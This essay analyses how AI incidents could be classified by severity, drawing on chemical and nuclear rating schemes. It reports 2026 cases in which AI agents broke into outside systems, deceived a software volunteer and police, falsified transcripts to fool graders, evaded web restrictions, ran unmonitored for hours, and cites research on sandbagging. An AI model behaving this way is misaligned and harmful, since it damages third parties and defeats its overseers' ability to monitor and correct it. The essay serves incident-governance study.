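The 2026 cases give this view a good deal of support. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that installed Mythos 5's package belonged to security vendors, which run new packages in closed environments to check them. An ordinary company that installed it would not have had that protection. AISI wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

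The research model that stopped its attack is the clearest example. Anthropic replayed that run from various points, and the model continued the attack in most of the replays, so the company said the original outcome may have been "lucky". In a simulation Anthropic built resembling the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. According to The Decoder, METR proposes that investigators establish whether the agent would have been willing to do something worse in other circumstances.

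Anthropic warns that such simulations may not represent real behavior. A rule that relied on them would also let the developer choose the model settings, the starting point and the number of attempts, so two developers with identical events could report different results.

The chemical industry partly accepts the argument from luck, since it counts leaks that hurt nobody if they exceed a threshold quantity. A class for AI events would also need a minimum threshold.

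Without a minimum threshold, the class would include many trivial events. An agent that signs up for a newsletter while testing a web form has acted on an outside system without instructions. A developer that searched 481 million transcripts would find many such cases, while one that searched none would report no cases that year.

A rough equivalent of the quantity threshold is what the agent could have done from the position it had reached. At Hugging Face, agents had administrator control, including the ability to change private source code. They did little with it, and Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write its technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But they could have used the same control to damage software that other people rely on, so with bad luck the event could have been far worse. An agent filling in a visa form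 had only the access that any member of the public has, so even bad luck could hardly have made that event serious.

Investigators can often tell from the victim's own records whether an agent gained access, without guessing what it would have done next. But access is a poor measure of how serious a deception is. The false tip needed no special access, yet with worse luck detectives might have spent days on it or questioned an innocent person. A test for agents would need a separate condition for acts that mislead people, perhaps limited to cases where someone with power over others, such as a police officer, relied on the falsehood.

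### Lasting damage, and agents that nobody stops

Opponents would reserve the top class for lasting damage or for an agent that its operator could not stop. They could argue that the public will learn to ignore the label if the class includes 20 incomplete forms. There is little doubt that injuries and explosions belong in the top class, and it should be as clear which AI events do.

Much of the damage in 2026 was repairable. Hugging Face replaced its credentials and rebuilt its machines, and GitHub worked with AISI to remove what the agents had left behind. But some effects could not be undone. Nobody can rule out that a stranger copied private data while it was in a public repository. The records that Opus 4.7 deleted may have been recoverable if the company had a backup. "Lasting damage" would then depend on how well the victim had prepared, so identical attacks on two companies could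 get different ratings.

Data theft also fits the condition badly. A victim can make a stolen password useless by replacing it, but can't undo the theft of a file. A strict reading would count every copied customer record as lasting damage, so most of the year's break-ins would qualify. Almost none would qualify on a loose reading based on whether the victim is operating normally again.

The condition about stopping the agent sounds clearer, but an agent may be easy to switch off in principle, and that doesn't help the victim if nobody is watching it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote that an authorized person must be able to halt a model at any point in its work, according to Entrepreneur's *Claude Submitted a Fake Homicide Tip to Police*. In practice the operators rarely tried to stop their agents. Nobody at Anthropic stopped the seven runs that produced its four break-ins,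 though each run lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. OpenAI did not know that its agents were inside Hugging Face, and many of their runs simply ended on July 12.

Shutting everything down also took OpenAI some time. It stopped the active hacking tests soon after the July 19 alert. By July 23 it had reported shutting down every workload that used that family of research models, but on July 29 it found and shut down one more version. A run's effects could also continue after it ended. On July 19, agents from a different model recovered secret keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access.

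Anthropic's experiments suggest that instructions do not reliably keep a model within its limits. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run with a reminder to stay within the task's scope, the model stopped 90% of the time if it had just read the reminder, but 40% of the time if it had taken three turns since. In the January case, Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task, so the test was at fault as well as the model.

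A workable version of this condition would measure how long an agent acted against outsiders before its operator stopped it. The operator would have to record that time even if no one had tried to intervene. AISI's three days and its response within an hour could then be compared with Anthropic's unnoticed runs. Developers would also have a reason to watch their agents. If the condition covered only agents that resisted being stopped, a developer that never looked would have nothing to report.

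### Does it matter what the agent intended?

Observers have described the intent behind the same event very differently. The White House task force called the October cases "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government and other systems, and fraud normally implies intent to deceive. Anthropic wrote that Claude appeared to have been producing example content for its task when it submitted the police tip, according to a CBS News passage quoted by PJ Media.

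Investigators with access to the transcripts also disagree about the agents' aims. OpenAI concluded that its agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions to the test online. METR thought the attack seemed aimed mainly at understanding how the automated scorer worked, and less at stealing the answers. METR also found agents that recognized the attack as outside their task and joined in anyway. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, but a company's intent is weak evidence of how its agents reasoned.

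In July, Anthropic judged its cases closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment (the model's tendency to act as its developer intends), because the models repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation in their written reasoning. It later wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. When separate copies of Mythos 5 were shown individual pieces of evidence from the run, they judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly treated the evidence as real in its reasoning for about 1% of its actions. Anthropic now attributes the behavior to biased reasoning and recklessness, though it found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

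These findings matter for prevention, since a model that disregards evidence may do so again in a test with better containment. But they are a poor basis for classification, because a developer has to classify an event within days, and Anthropic needed weeks, several research methods and a published correction to reach its present view of three events. A rule that gave "honest mistakes" a lower class would also reward developers for readily accepting their models' explanations.

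Concealment is easier to establish than intent because it leaves evidence. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained successful falsifications, all small, in which an agent made it look as though it had run a different command. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Both statements can be true only if those logs were separate from the transcripts METR read. OpenAI also found little sign of attempts to fool human reviewers, as opposed to automated graders. Even so, a falsified transcript makes every later statement about harm less certain, whoever the agent wanted to fool. This is a reason to rate an event higher, and a model's claim of innocence should not reduce the rating.

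### When an outsider says no

Several of the year's worst attempts failed because third parties blocked them. A volunteer rejected the malicious code, and Philadelphia's spam filter caught the false tip. If ratings counted only completed harm, these attempts would be rated lower because they were blocked.

The chemical industry's severity score gives a plant credit for what its dike holds back, but the plant paid for that dike. A volunteer who spots a fake contributor is not one of the developer's safeguards. Giving the developer credit for the volunteer's alertness would make its record depend on whom its agents happened to approach.

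Still, an attempt that gained nothing seems to fit better in the agencies' category of a control near miss than alongside successful breaches. Computers connected to the internet constantly block unwanted requests, and the failed attack on the Education Department's website sounds much like one of those requests. If it ranked with the breach of Hugging Face, readers could no longer tell from the rating whether anyone got in.

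The volunteer's refusal alone cannot settle how to rate AISI's case. The code never got into the project, but the agent had already invented identities, used them on a real person and sent harmful files to others. It would be fairer to rate each action in such an episode separately. The refusal would lower the rating of the attempt to insert code, but not the rating of the deception, which had already reached a person.

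### Many agents, and the developer's own systems

Anthropic says, as reassurance, that each of its incidents involved a single copy of the model and no coordination. The number of agents does matter. METR found that the agents at OpenAI together reached milestones they could not have reached alone, partly because some of them risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. One agent sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board during its active periods. Stopping that agent might have slowed the others but would not have stopped them.

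The number of agents is still a poor threshold. One agent published the package that ran on 15 systems, and a developer can divide the same work among ten agents or a thousand. Counting agents also doesn't settle how many events took place. AISI's case can be counted as one security incident, ten runs or 19 actions, and Anthropic treated four runs against the same company as one incident. A standard would have to choose a unit, and the episode is the natural one if it groups actions that share a victim or build on one another. The actions of the 700 agents at Hugging Face would then count as one event, and the record would note the number of agents.

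An emphasis on outside parties has one serious gap. A test that requires an outside victim would leave out the activity of July 19, when agents took administrator control of part of OpenAI's own cloud systems. They obtained credentials for the services that store the company's secrets and manage access to its cloud, and they may have exposed a limited part of its internal systems to the internet. OpenAI says this activity did not contribute to the Hugging Face breach. No outsider is known to have been harmed.

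If AI developers followed the chemical standard, an agent's action could count even if it affected only the developer's own systems, because Tier 1 includes burns and explosions that never affect anyone beyond the plant's fence. The boundary in that standard is the wall of the vessel, and the equivalent for an agent is the limit of what its operator allowed. A developer's own systems may also hold model weights and the tools that staff use to monitor agents, so an agent that controlled them could do more harm than one that had broken into a small company.

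Not every breach of an internal limit is that serious. The agents that used link shorteners to get around Anthropic's web restrictions broke a rule, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that they gained control of anything important. Breaches inside and outside the developer's systems could be judged by the same test, which is what the agent could have done from the position it reached.

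## How can severity be measured when no quantity is released?

A refinery can estimate the weight of a leak, but there is no unit for what an AI agent could have done from the position it reached, or for a dangerous answer. A copy of a model's weights is also much the same whether or not the model is harmless. The chemical and nuclear industries already rate some events without measuring a quantity released, and four of their methods could carry over to AI. A group of AI policy researchers proposed a fifth method in 2026.

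A hypothetical event makes the five easier to compare. A developer is testing an agent built on a model that is above its capability threshold for cyberattacks. A misconfigured gateway gives the agent internet access, and for 40 hours it attacks real companies. It breaks into three of them, in two countries. One distributes software updates to 2,000 business customers, and the agent gains administrator control of the system that sends out the updates, but changes nothing. The developer then notices and stops the run. Nobody is injured, and the three companies spend a total of $60,000 on repairs.

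### Consequences alone

The industrial standard already classifies a steam release by its consequences alone. An AI version would need three triggers: injury, direct cost and an official protective order.

The injury trigger carries over unchanged. The cost trigger could cover rebuilding machines, restoring data and replacing credentials, but not lost business. At the industrial threshold of $100,000, the invented event falls short of Tier 1. Another $50,000 of rebuilding work by one victim's engineers would have made it Tier 1, even if the agent had done the same things.

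Financial thresholds vary widely between rules. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers computer failures at financial firms, uses a financial impact above €100,000 as one mark of a "major" incident, according to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026). California's definition of catastrophic risk starts at $1 billion, roughly ten thousand times as much. Gomez and colleagues point out that a single death, or damage in the tens of thousands of dollars, could be severe in some settings and still fall far below California's figures for a catastrophe.

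In industry, the trigger is an order telling the community to evacuate or shelter. The closest AI equivalent would be an order telling possible victims to protect themselves, for example by disconnecting a compromised product. Such an order is attractive as a trigger because an outsider issues it on a known date. An order addressed to the developer would not count. Governments issue orders for many reasons, and if any order counted, the US restriction on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 would trigger Tier 1 even if Anthropic was right that the bypass behind it was minor.

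The main weakness is that harm often occurs late and where the developer cannot see it. Gomez and colleagues give the example of the mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada. OpenAI had closed the shooter's account for violent activity but had not alerted the police, because the case did not meet its internal threshold for a credible and imminent risk. The shooting happened later, so there was no consequence to rate when OpenAI closed the account.

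Even after an attack, it may be unclear whether the model contributed, whereas investigators can usually tell whether steam caused a burn. The test used for the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases, is whether the harm would have occurred without the AI system. Some researchers who have studied the database argue that nobody can know this.

### Barriers lost

Nuclear regulators rate events on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES). Experts convened by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency developed it in 1990 to communicate the safety significance of events, according to the IAEA's *INES User's Manual* (2009). The scale has seven levels, and the European Nuclear Society describes each as about ten times as severe as the one below. Nuclear Engineering International lists Chernobyl at level 7, Three Mile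 Island at level 5, and a 1999 accident at Tokaimura, Japan, that fatally irradiated workers at level 4.

Energy Encyclopedia's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* lists three criteria for rating an event: its effect on people and the environment, damage to radiological barriers or contamination inside the facility, and its effect on "defence in depth", the layers of protection meant to prevent or limit an accident. Raters can assign a level for weakened defenses even if no radiation has reached anyone, but this criterion alone cannot take an event above level 3.

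For facilities such as fuel plants and shut-down reactors, the rating for weakened defenses depends on how many independent safety layers were left and how bad the accident could have been if those had failed too.

| Independent safety layers left | Worst possible accident is level 5 to 7 | Worst possible accident is level 3 or 4 | Worst possible accident is level 1 or 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than three | 0 | 0 | 0 |
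| Three | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Two | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| One or none | 3 | 2 | 1 |

To use this for AI, a developer would replace the worst possible accident with the worst the model could do, judged by its capability thresholds, and count the safeguards that still worked. In the invented event, the developer relied on a closed network, the model's training to stay within its task, and live monitoring. The network was open and the training failed. The monitoring worked, but it took 40 hours. That leaves one safeguard, so the event is level 3 if the model could contribute to a disaster at the top of the scale.

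The severity level depends heavily on what counts as a layer. The developer could argue that the update company's own checks would have caught a malicious update and that, if they failed, customers' security software would have caught it. Together with the monitoring, that would make three layers, and the event would be level 1. A standard would therefore have to list the layers before any event and exclude the victims' own protections, since the developer neither built nor tested them.

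The layers also have to be independent. A power station can give its second pump a separate power supply, so that one failure does not stop both. If an AI developer trains an agent to behave and then sets a second copy of the same model to watch it, one blind spot could defeat both safeguards. Gomez and colleagues cite research finding that "algorithmic monoculture", the use of one model in many places, produces correlated errors. Some AI safeguards are also too unreliable to count as a whole layer. For example, reminders to stay within scope often failed in Anthropic's replays.

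Designers of a severity scale that covers both lost barriers and actual harm also have to decide how much of one equals the other. An older IAEA description of INES rated the smallest off-site release on the scale, one giving a dose of about a tenth of the public's annual limit, at level 3. Level 3 is also the highest rating for weakened defenses, so a plant that had lost all its protection but released nothing could rank the same as one that had slightly irradiated its neighbors. Designers of an AI scale would have to make similar judgments, such as how to rank an agent that defeated every safeguard but caused no harm against one that deleted a small company's records.

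### How close the event came to disaster

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) measures how close a reactor event came to disaster by estimating how likely it was to end in core damage, in which the reactor's fuel overheats and breaks down. Its Accident Sequence Precursor program has reviewed events at American reactors this way since 1979.

The NRC's analysts start from a computer model of the plant, which contains the chains of failures that could lead to core damage and a probability of failure for each pump, valve, generator and operator action. They mark whatever failed in the event as failed and leave everything else at its usual probability of failure, including equipment that happened to work during the event. The result is the conditional core damage probability, the chance of core damage given what went wrong. If equipment was broken but nothing else happened, they calculate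 how much the chance of core damage rose while it was broken.

An event is a precursor if the result is at least 1 in 1,000,000, and a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000. A simplified case shows the arithmetic. A plant loses its outside power supply, and one of its two backup generators does not start. The other one starts, so the lights stay on. If that generator fails 2% of the time, and staff would fail to restore power soon enough 5% of the time, the conditional probability is:

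0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000

In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a cavity through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The lining held, but the NRC's analysts put the added chance of core damage at about 6 in 1,000, which made the event a significant precursor.

The method addresses the complaint that luck decided how the AI events of 2026 ended, because analysts give no credit for luck. For the invented event, it would estimate the chance that the agent's control of the update system would have led to a catastrophe on the scale that California's law describes. Every number below is invented, and three reasonable people could each choose a different column.

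| Step toward catastrophe | Low guess | Middle guess | High guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent sends out a harmful update | 0.5% | 5% | 30% |
| The company's checks miss it | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| The update causes a catastrophe | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| All three happen | 1 in 2,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 133 |
| Class under the NRC's cut-offs | Below the scale | Precursor | Significant precursor |

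The high result is 15,000 times the low one, and the same event could fall into any of the three classes depending on the estimates used. The estimates differ by a factor of 60 for the agent's behavior, 5 for the company's checks and 50 for the final step, and these differences multiply.

Evidence could narrow some of these ranges. A developer could replay the run many times to see how often the agent sends out an update, as Anthropic did with its own incidents, although the results would depend on the replay setup. The update company could test its checks with harmless samples. The estimate for the final step would remain a guess, because no AI agent has caused a catastrophe. The NRC, by contrast, has decades of records of pumps and generators starting or failing to start. It also has one agreed bad outcome, core damage, while an AI developer would have to choose among several.

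A pump may fail once in a thousand starts, each time for an unrelated reason, but a thousand copies of one model in the same situation may all make the same choice. A failure probability measured in one setting could therefore be badly wrong in another.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) considers quantitative modeling best practice in safety-critical industries and recommends that risk managers use it wherever possible. For some AI risks, where estimates have unacceptably large error bars, it recommends systematic qualitative modeling of possible harms. The invented event seems to be such a case.

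Ratios are more reliable than absolute values. Suppose another agent gains the same control at a company whose checks miss 2% of harmful updates instead of 20%. Its event is a tenth as severe, because the unknown chance that a harmful update would cause a catastrophe is the same in both cases and cancels out. A developer could rank similar events this way, but a Tier 1 class needs a fixed cut-off, which ratios can't provide. Outsiders would also have to supply the values shared across events. The NRC's analysts make their own estimates rather than relying on the plant's owner, who would have a reason to prefer low ones.

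### Hazard class times exposure

The table of threshold quantities rests on two facts about a leak: how dangerous the material is, and how much escaped. An AI standard could keep this structure. The model's capability thresholds would take the place of the hazard category, and some count of exposure would replace kilograms. The severity of an event would then be:

severity ratio = exposure ÷ threshold for that class of model

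A ratio of 1 or more would make the event Tier 1. Exposure needs a different count for each kind of release. The figures in this table are invented and only illustrate the calculation.

| Class of model | Usable copies of the weights outside | Accounts that wrongly had access | Agent's running time against outsiders | Outside systems under the agent's control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the developer's highest threshold | 1 | 1 | 1 hour | 1 |
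| Above a lower threshold only | 1 | 10 | 10 hours | 10 |
| Below every threshold | No Tier 1 | No Tier 1 | 100 hours | 100 |

The model in the invented event belongs in the middle row. It ran for 40 hours, four times the threshold for that measure, and entered three systems, 0.3 times the threshold. The larger ratio should set the severity, because running time and systems reached measure the same exposure, and adding them, as the chemical industry adds the components of a mixture, would count it twice. The event is therefore Tier 1 at four times the threshold, which would get 3 points for quantity on the industrial severity score. The same event would be 40 times the threshold and get 27 points if the model were in the top row, and would not be Tier 1 if the model were in the bottom row.

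European law contains both parts of this idea. DORA's rules classify a computer incident at a financial firm as major if it affects a critical service and crosses set thresholds. Gomez and colleagues list these thresholds, which include more than 100,000 affected clients or more than 10% of users, a duration over 24 hours, and effects in two or more member states. The Seveso III Directive, on industrial sites that handle dangerous substances, imposes duties before any accident, according to what a site holds and how much of it. An AI developer could likewise know the class of each of its models before any event, and would only have to count the exposure afterward.

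Ten tonnes of propane can do more damage than one, but ten stolen copies of a model are hardly worse than one, because the thief can make more for free. Both rows with a threshold for copies therefore set it at 1, and the ratio adds little once a copy is out. Running time is an even cruder measure of severity. An agent that spends 40 hours scanning for weaknesses and finds none has a longer running time than an agent that takes over a hospital's network in ten minutes, which is a reason to keep the column for systems under control.

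Nobody has evidence for how the columns should be weighed against each other either. The table implies that ten wrongly opened accounts are as serious as ten hours of an agent attacking outsiders, and there is no AI equivalent of toxicology to test that.

The hazard class may also be wrong, because developers assign it from tests. Gomez and colleagues cite research showing that models sometimes deliberately underperform on tests of their abilities, which is called sandbagging, and conclude that a single round of tests is not enough to base a trigger on. If a model hid an ability, its developer would put it in too low a row, and an event involving that ability might not register as Tier 1. Poor tests can cause the same error without any deception.

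Exposure can also far exceed harm. In the SolarWinds campaign, hackers altered software updates that reached roughly 18,000 organizations, but went on to break into only a small share of them. An exposure count would rate the event on all 18,000. That is defensible as a measure of how badly containment failed, but readers would need to know that it is not a count of victims.

### Immediate triggers and a harm scale

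Gomez and colleagues designed their framework to decide when an AI incident needs an international response. An assessor works through eight criteria in order, and the incident ends up as an escalation, an alert or no action. After checking that an AI system helped cause the incident, the assessor looks for three conditions that justify escalation at once, without any confirmed harm:

- the system gave expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
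- someone exfiltrated the weights of a model that would give significant uplift without its safeguards, and nobody has confirmed that the copy is contained;
- the developer has no confirmed ability to intervene in, correct or shut down a system or network of agents.

The researchers chose events that leave little time to act, that are likely to cause severe and perhaps irreversible harm if nobody acts, and in which no single organization can see both the danger developing and the harm occurring. Public health has a similar list. Under World Health Organization rules, a country must always report a case of smallpox, however mild the outbreak looks.

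For everything else, the assessor sorts the harm into categories, such as physical harm, financial loss, privacy and democratic norms, and rates each on five levels: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. A severe or catastrophic rating in any one category leads to escalation. A lower-rated incident can still escalate if its effects cross borders, and a serious near miss can lead to an alert if the same failure could affect other developers or countries.

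The group tested the framework on ten documented incidents. Five led to escalation, two to alerts and three to no action. The framework worked well for separate, severe events with a clear cause, such as the espionage campaign that used Claude Code, but several kinds of harm did not fit its severity scale.

The largest gap concerned psychological harm and manipulation. In January 2026 xAI's chatbot Grok produced sexualized images of people without their consent, peaking at about 6,700 an hour. Another test case was the psychological harm that some ChatGPT users suffer. Both reached level 3 in several categories and level 4 in none, because level 4 is calibrated to tangible losses and the framework has no rule for combining categories. Both still led to escalation because the harm crossed borders. The group calls its severity test "essentially non-functional" for this kind of harm. The paper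 is inconsistent about the Grok case, since it also says the severity test caught it once the assessors treated the images as a group.

The scale also doesn't account for who the victims are. Nearly 10% of the Grok material that one organization recovered showed minors, but the assessors had no way to raise the rating for that.

Another gap was harm that nearly happened. Security researchers got into the exposed database of Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in less than three minutes. It held about 35,000 emails and 1.5 million access tokens. The researchers reported the flaw, and the operator closed it within hours. The actual harm rated level 2 or 3, but criminals could have caused harm at level 4 or 5 if they had found the database first. Only the final criterion, on near misses, covered the case. The agent break-ins of 2026 raise the same problem.

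The last gap is continuous harm. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, some 500,000 people, show signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. If this were treated as an incident, it would have no start or end and would stay escalated permanently. Gomez and colleagues suggest responding when the rate rises abnormally, as banks do with fraud losses. A Tier 1 count needs separate events, so such harms would fit better in the lower tiers, as a rate that developers track over time.

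The invented event shows that the framework would need changes before it could measure severity. The developer could stop the agent as soon as it noticed, so none of the immediate triggers applies on a literal reading. The $60,000 of repairs would probably rate level 2 or 3. The event would still lead to escalation because there is confirmed harm in two countries, and the framework sets no minimum for such harm. If all three companies had been in one country, the result would probably have been an alert. Distinguishing between these cases is sensible for deciding whether governments need to talk to each other, but it is a poor measure of how bad the event was.

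The five levels would also have to give the same result whoever applied them. In the MIT AI Risk Repository, the source of the scale's measurable criteria, human raters and a language model disagreed about severity 20% of the time. Gomez and colleagues consider that rate unacceptable for deciding when to act. Two trained people might agree more often, but this comparison is no evidence that they would.

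### What each method needs in the first days

A developer usually has to make its first decision about an event with few facts. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado (2026) note that the developer that first sees a theft of weights or a credible weapons threat is unlikely to see the harm that follows. They recommend working out in advance who can observe each stage of an incident. The table applies this to the five methods and gives their results for the invented event three days after discovery, when the repairs are unfinished and the companies are still checking their records.

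| Method | What someone must know | Who knows it | Known within days? | Invented event on day three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequences alone | Injuries, repair costs, protective orders | Victims and authorities | Orders yes, injuries often, costs rarely | Not Tier 1 so far |
| Barriers lost | Which safeguards failed and which held | The developer | Mostly, if it listed them beforehand | Level 3 |
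| Conditional probability | The chance of each further step to disaster | Nobody, except where tests exist | No | Anywhere from 1 in 2,000,000 to about 1 in 133 |
| Hazard class times exposure | The model's class, and the copies, accounts, hours or systems involved | The developer, and victims for systems reached | Class and hours usually, copies and systems less often | At least four times the threshold |
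| Triggers and a harm scale | Whether a trigger applies, then the level of harm | The developer for triggers, victims for harm | Triggers usually, harm rarely | No trigger; level 2 or 3 so far |

The methods that work early depend on facts the developer already holds: the model's class, the safeguards in place, and the logs of what the agent did. This could bias the rating, because the developer has the most to lose from a high one. Lists written before the event and logs that outsiders can read reduce this risk. Consequences are harder for a developer to dispute, but they come last, and in the hypothetical event they might never reach Tier 1.

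The differences are clearer when weights are stolen. On the third day, the developer may know only that an intruder reached the server. It has no consequences to report and no basis for estimating a probability. It knows the model's class immediately but not whether any copy was taken, so the rating depends on whether the standard presumes a copy when the logs are missing. The exfiltration trigger in the escalation framework includes a similar presumption about what happens after a theft, since it applies until someone confirms that the stolen copy is contained.

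Early severity ratings are provisional, and the nuclear scale allows for that. According to Energy Encyclopedia's *INES Scale*, the country where an accident happened rates it, and if the facts are unclear or the danger continues, it issues a temporary rating that it can change later. The rating is also separate from the duty to warn other countries. Under the convention that followed Chernobyl, a country must notify the IAEA if an accident's radiological consequences could cross a border, whatever level it later assigns. An AI developer could likewise report an event at once and decide its tier later.

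There are two ways to set a temporary rating. One is to count only what is established, so that the rating can rise as investigators find more. Exposure works like this, since the invented event might turn out to have involved a fourth company but will never involve fewer than three. The other is to assume the worst and lower the rating as evidence arrives. For harm that may be irreversible, Gomez and colleagues would start with the worst estimate consistent with the first reports, because an official who plays an event down too early may lose the chance to respond. They divide recovery into four stages, which take progressively longer to judge: whether the process can be stopped (hours), whether the developer can regain control (days to weeks), whether the damaged systems can be restored (weeks to months), and whether society can recover (possibly years).

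That reasoning suits emergency officials, for whom a false alarm does less harm than a missed catastrophe, but it suits an annual count less well. If every uncertain event were entered at the highest severity, the published total would consist largely of events awaiting a downgrade, and the developers that argued hardest for downgrades would have the best records. However, counting only what is established rewards developers that do not investigate further. A standard could set a deadline for the developer to confirm or change each provisional rating, and require an outside reviewer to approve any reduction. The European Code's schedule of updates at least every four weeks would give the reviewer information to work from.

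## How would rival definitions sort the events known so far?

A definition that works well on invented events can still sort real ones badly. The three illustrative drafts below show the range of choices. No organization has proposed them in this form.

- Harm only: an event is Tier 1 if a frontier model contributes to a death, an injury or at least $100,000 of direct damage.
- Boundary only: an event is Tier 1 if there is any unplanned crossing of the barriers and limits that contain a model's weights, its dangerous abilities or its agents' actions.
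- Industrial form: an event is Tier 1 if there is such a crossing and it also has at least one of six listed results.

The six results are:

- a death, an injury or at least $100,000 of direct damage;
- an official order telling possible victims to protect themselves;
- a usable copy, outside the developer's control, of the weights of a model above a capability threshold;
- use of such a model by people its developer had shut out;
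- use, in a successful attack, of help that the safeguards were meant to withhold;
- unauthorized access by an agent to at least one computer system that belongs to someone else.

The $100,000 figure is the fire-damage threshold from API RP 754's 2021 edition, with the same exclusions for fines, inspections and lost business.

### Ten events in one table

Nine of these events happened, and the last is hypothetical.

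| Event | Harm only | Boundary only | Industrial form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | No | Probably | No |
| Leak of Meta's LLaMA weights, 2023 | No | Yes | No |
| Espionage campaign using Claude Code, 2025 | Unknown | Yes | Yes |
| Outsiders' use of Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | No | Yes | Probably |
| Mythos 5's malicious software package, 2026 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Break-in that Anthropic's research model abandoned, 2026 | No | Yes | Yes |
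| Hugging Face breach, 2026 | Unknown | Yes | Yes |
| Deception of a software volunteer in AISI's test, 2026 | No | Yes | No |
| Twenty visa applications by an Anthropic model | No | Yes | No |
| Hypothetical theft of a top model's weights, with no sign of use | No | Yes | Yes |
| Total | 0, and 2 unknown | 9, and 1 probable | 5, and 1 probable |

Two cells are marked "unknown" because nobody has published what the victims spent on repairs. Hugging Face rebuilt machines and replaced credentials. If an engineer's hour costs $100, reaching the threshold would take 1,000 hours, or ten engineers for two and a half weeks, so the breach could be above or below the threshold. The result would also depend on how the engineers' time is classified, because finding out what the agents had touched is inspection and replacing a password is repair, and one engineer may do both in an afternoon. The other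 break-ins were smaller, and nothing published suggests repairs on that scale.

The harm-only class is nearly empty partly because the table uses a strict reading of "contributes". OpenAI estimates that hundreds of thousands of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but the estimate does not show that ChatGPT caused any of those signs. A rater who accepted a looser link could put thousands of cases in the class.

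The Indian test is the only doubtful entry in the boundary column. Its classification depends on *The New Yorker*'s account that Microsoft bypassed the joint board that was supposed to review the model. If the board had cleared the test, the test was an ordinary limited launch.

The classifications in the industrial column are more open to dispute. Outsiders' use of Mythos Preview is Tier 1 only if the model was above a capability threshold. Anthropic had restricted the model for fear that hackers would exploit it, which suggests that it was. The research model's break-in counts as Tier 1 even though the model stopped on its own, because it had already gained access to a real company's application.

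The "No" for AISI's test is the hardest result to defend. The agents invented identities and pressed a real volunteer to approve malicious code. The volunteer refused, and no account describes the agents getting into anyone's system. But according to TRT Haber's *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu*, the institute called this the most serious case of AI deception documented so far. A top class that excluded this test but included a break-in the agent itself abandoned would look odd.

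Another trigger could fix this, but the result would depend on its wording. If the trigger were "an agent deceives a real person", AISI's case would probably move up, because the agents used false identities on somebody who then had to deal with them. If it were "a person acts on an agent's false statement", the case would stay out, because the volunteer didn't act on one. Anthropic's false murder tip would stay out under either wording, because a spam filter stopped it before any detective saw it.

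How the visa applications are classified depends on what "unauthorized" means. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that the model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form. The copy would not open, so the model filed the genuine form on the State Department's public website instead. The department said its systems were never compromised, so the model seems to have used the site as any member of the public could. But the White House task force called the October cases "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government and other systems, and a rater relying on that statement could mark the event Tier 1.

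Some alarming events fall outside all three drafts. TRT Haber also relays a September 2026 CNN report that a US military AI system falsely reported nuclear weapon components on a Chinese ship, and that military aircraft took off before officials noticed the error. Nobody was hurt in that account. No barrier failed either, because the system made the error while doing its assigned work. The event resembles the hydrogen explosion inside closed equipment, which the chemical industry investigates but does not count as a release.

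The totals are a poor guide to how many events each draft would catch in a year, because the ten cases are ones that drew attention. The other break-ins that became public in 2026 give a better idea for the industrial form. These are Claude Opus 4.7's theft of credentials, Opus 4.6's January intrusion, the breach of Australia's Medicare portal, and Gemini's attacks on three companies. Together with the four 2026 events already in the table, they bring the count for the whole industry to eight, or ten if each of Gemini's victims is a separate event.

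Investigators could study eight events a year one by one, but such a small count is a noisy measure of progress. If events occurred independently and at a steady rate, chance alone would typically move a yearly total of eight by about three in either direction (the square root of 8 is 2.8), so a fall from eight to five would be weak evidence of improvement. Events that share one cause, like those in Irregular's misconfigured test, would make the total vary even more.

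The boundary-only count would be many times larger. California's attorney general spoke of 80 known agent incidents, not including jailbreaks. A chatbot service that received 100,000 forbidden requests a day and let one in a thousand through would record 100 Tier 1 events a day, or 36,500 a year. The harm-only draft has the opposite fault, since it classifies the stolen top model the same way as twenty unprocessed forms.

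### Moving one threshold

The industrial draft classifies an agent's break-in as Tier 1 if it reaches at least one outside system. Raising that threshold removes events from Tier 1 in an order that has little to do with their severity.

| Outside systems needed | Abandoned break-in (1 system) | Mythos 5's package (15 systems) | Hugging Face (at least 41 systems) | Tier 1 events out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
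| 1 | Tier 1 | Tier 1 | Tier 1 | 6 |
| 10 | Lower tier | Tier 1 | Tier 1 | 5 |
| 100 | Lower tier | Lower tier | Lower tier | 3 |

The espionage campaign, the use of Mythos Preview and the hypothetical theft remain at the bottom whatever this threshold is. A threshold of 100 is too high, because the Hugging Face breach would then stay in Tier 1 only if its repair bill turned out to be large enough.

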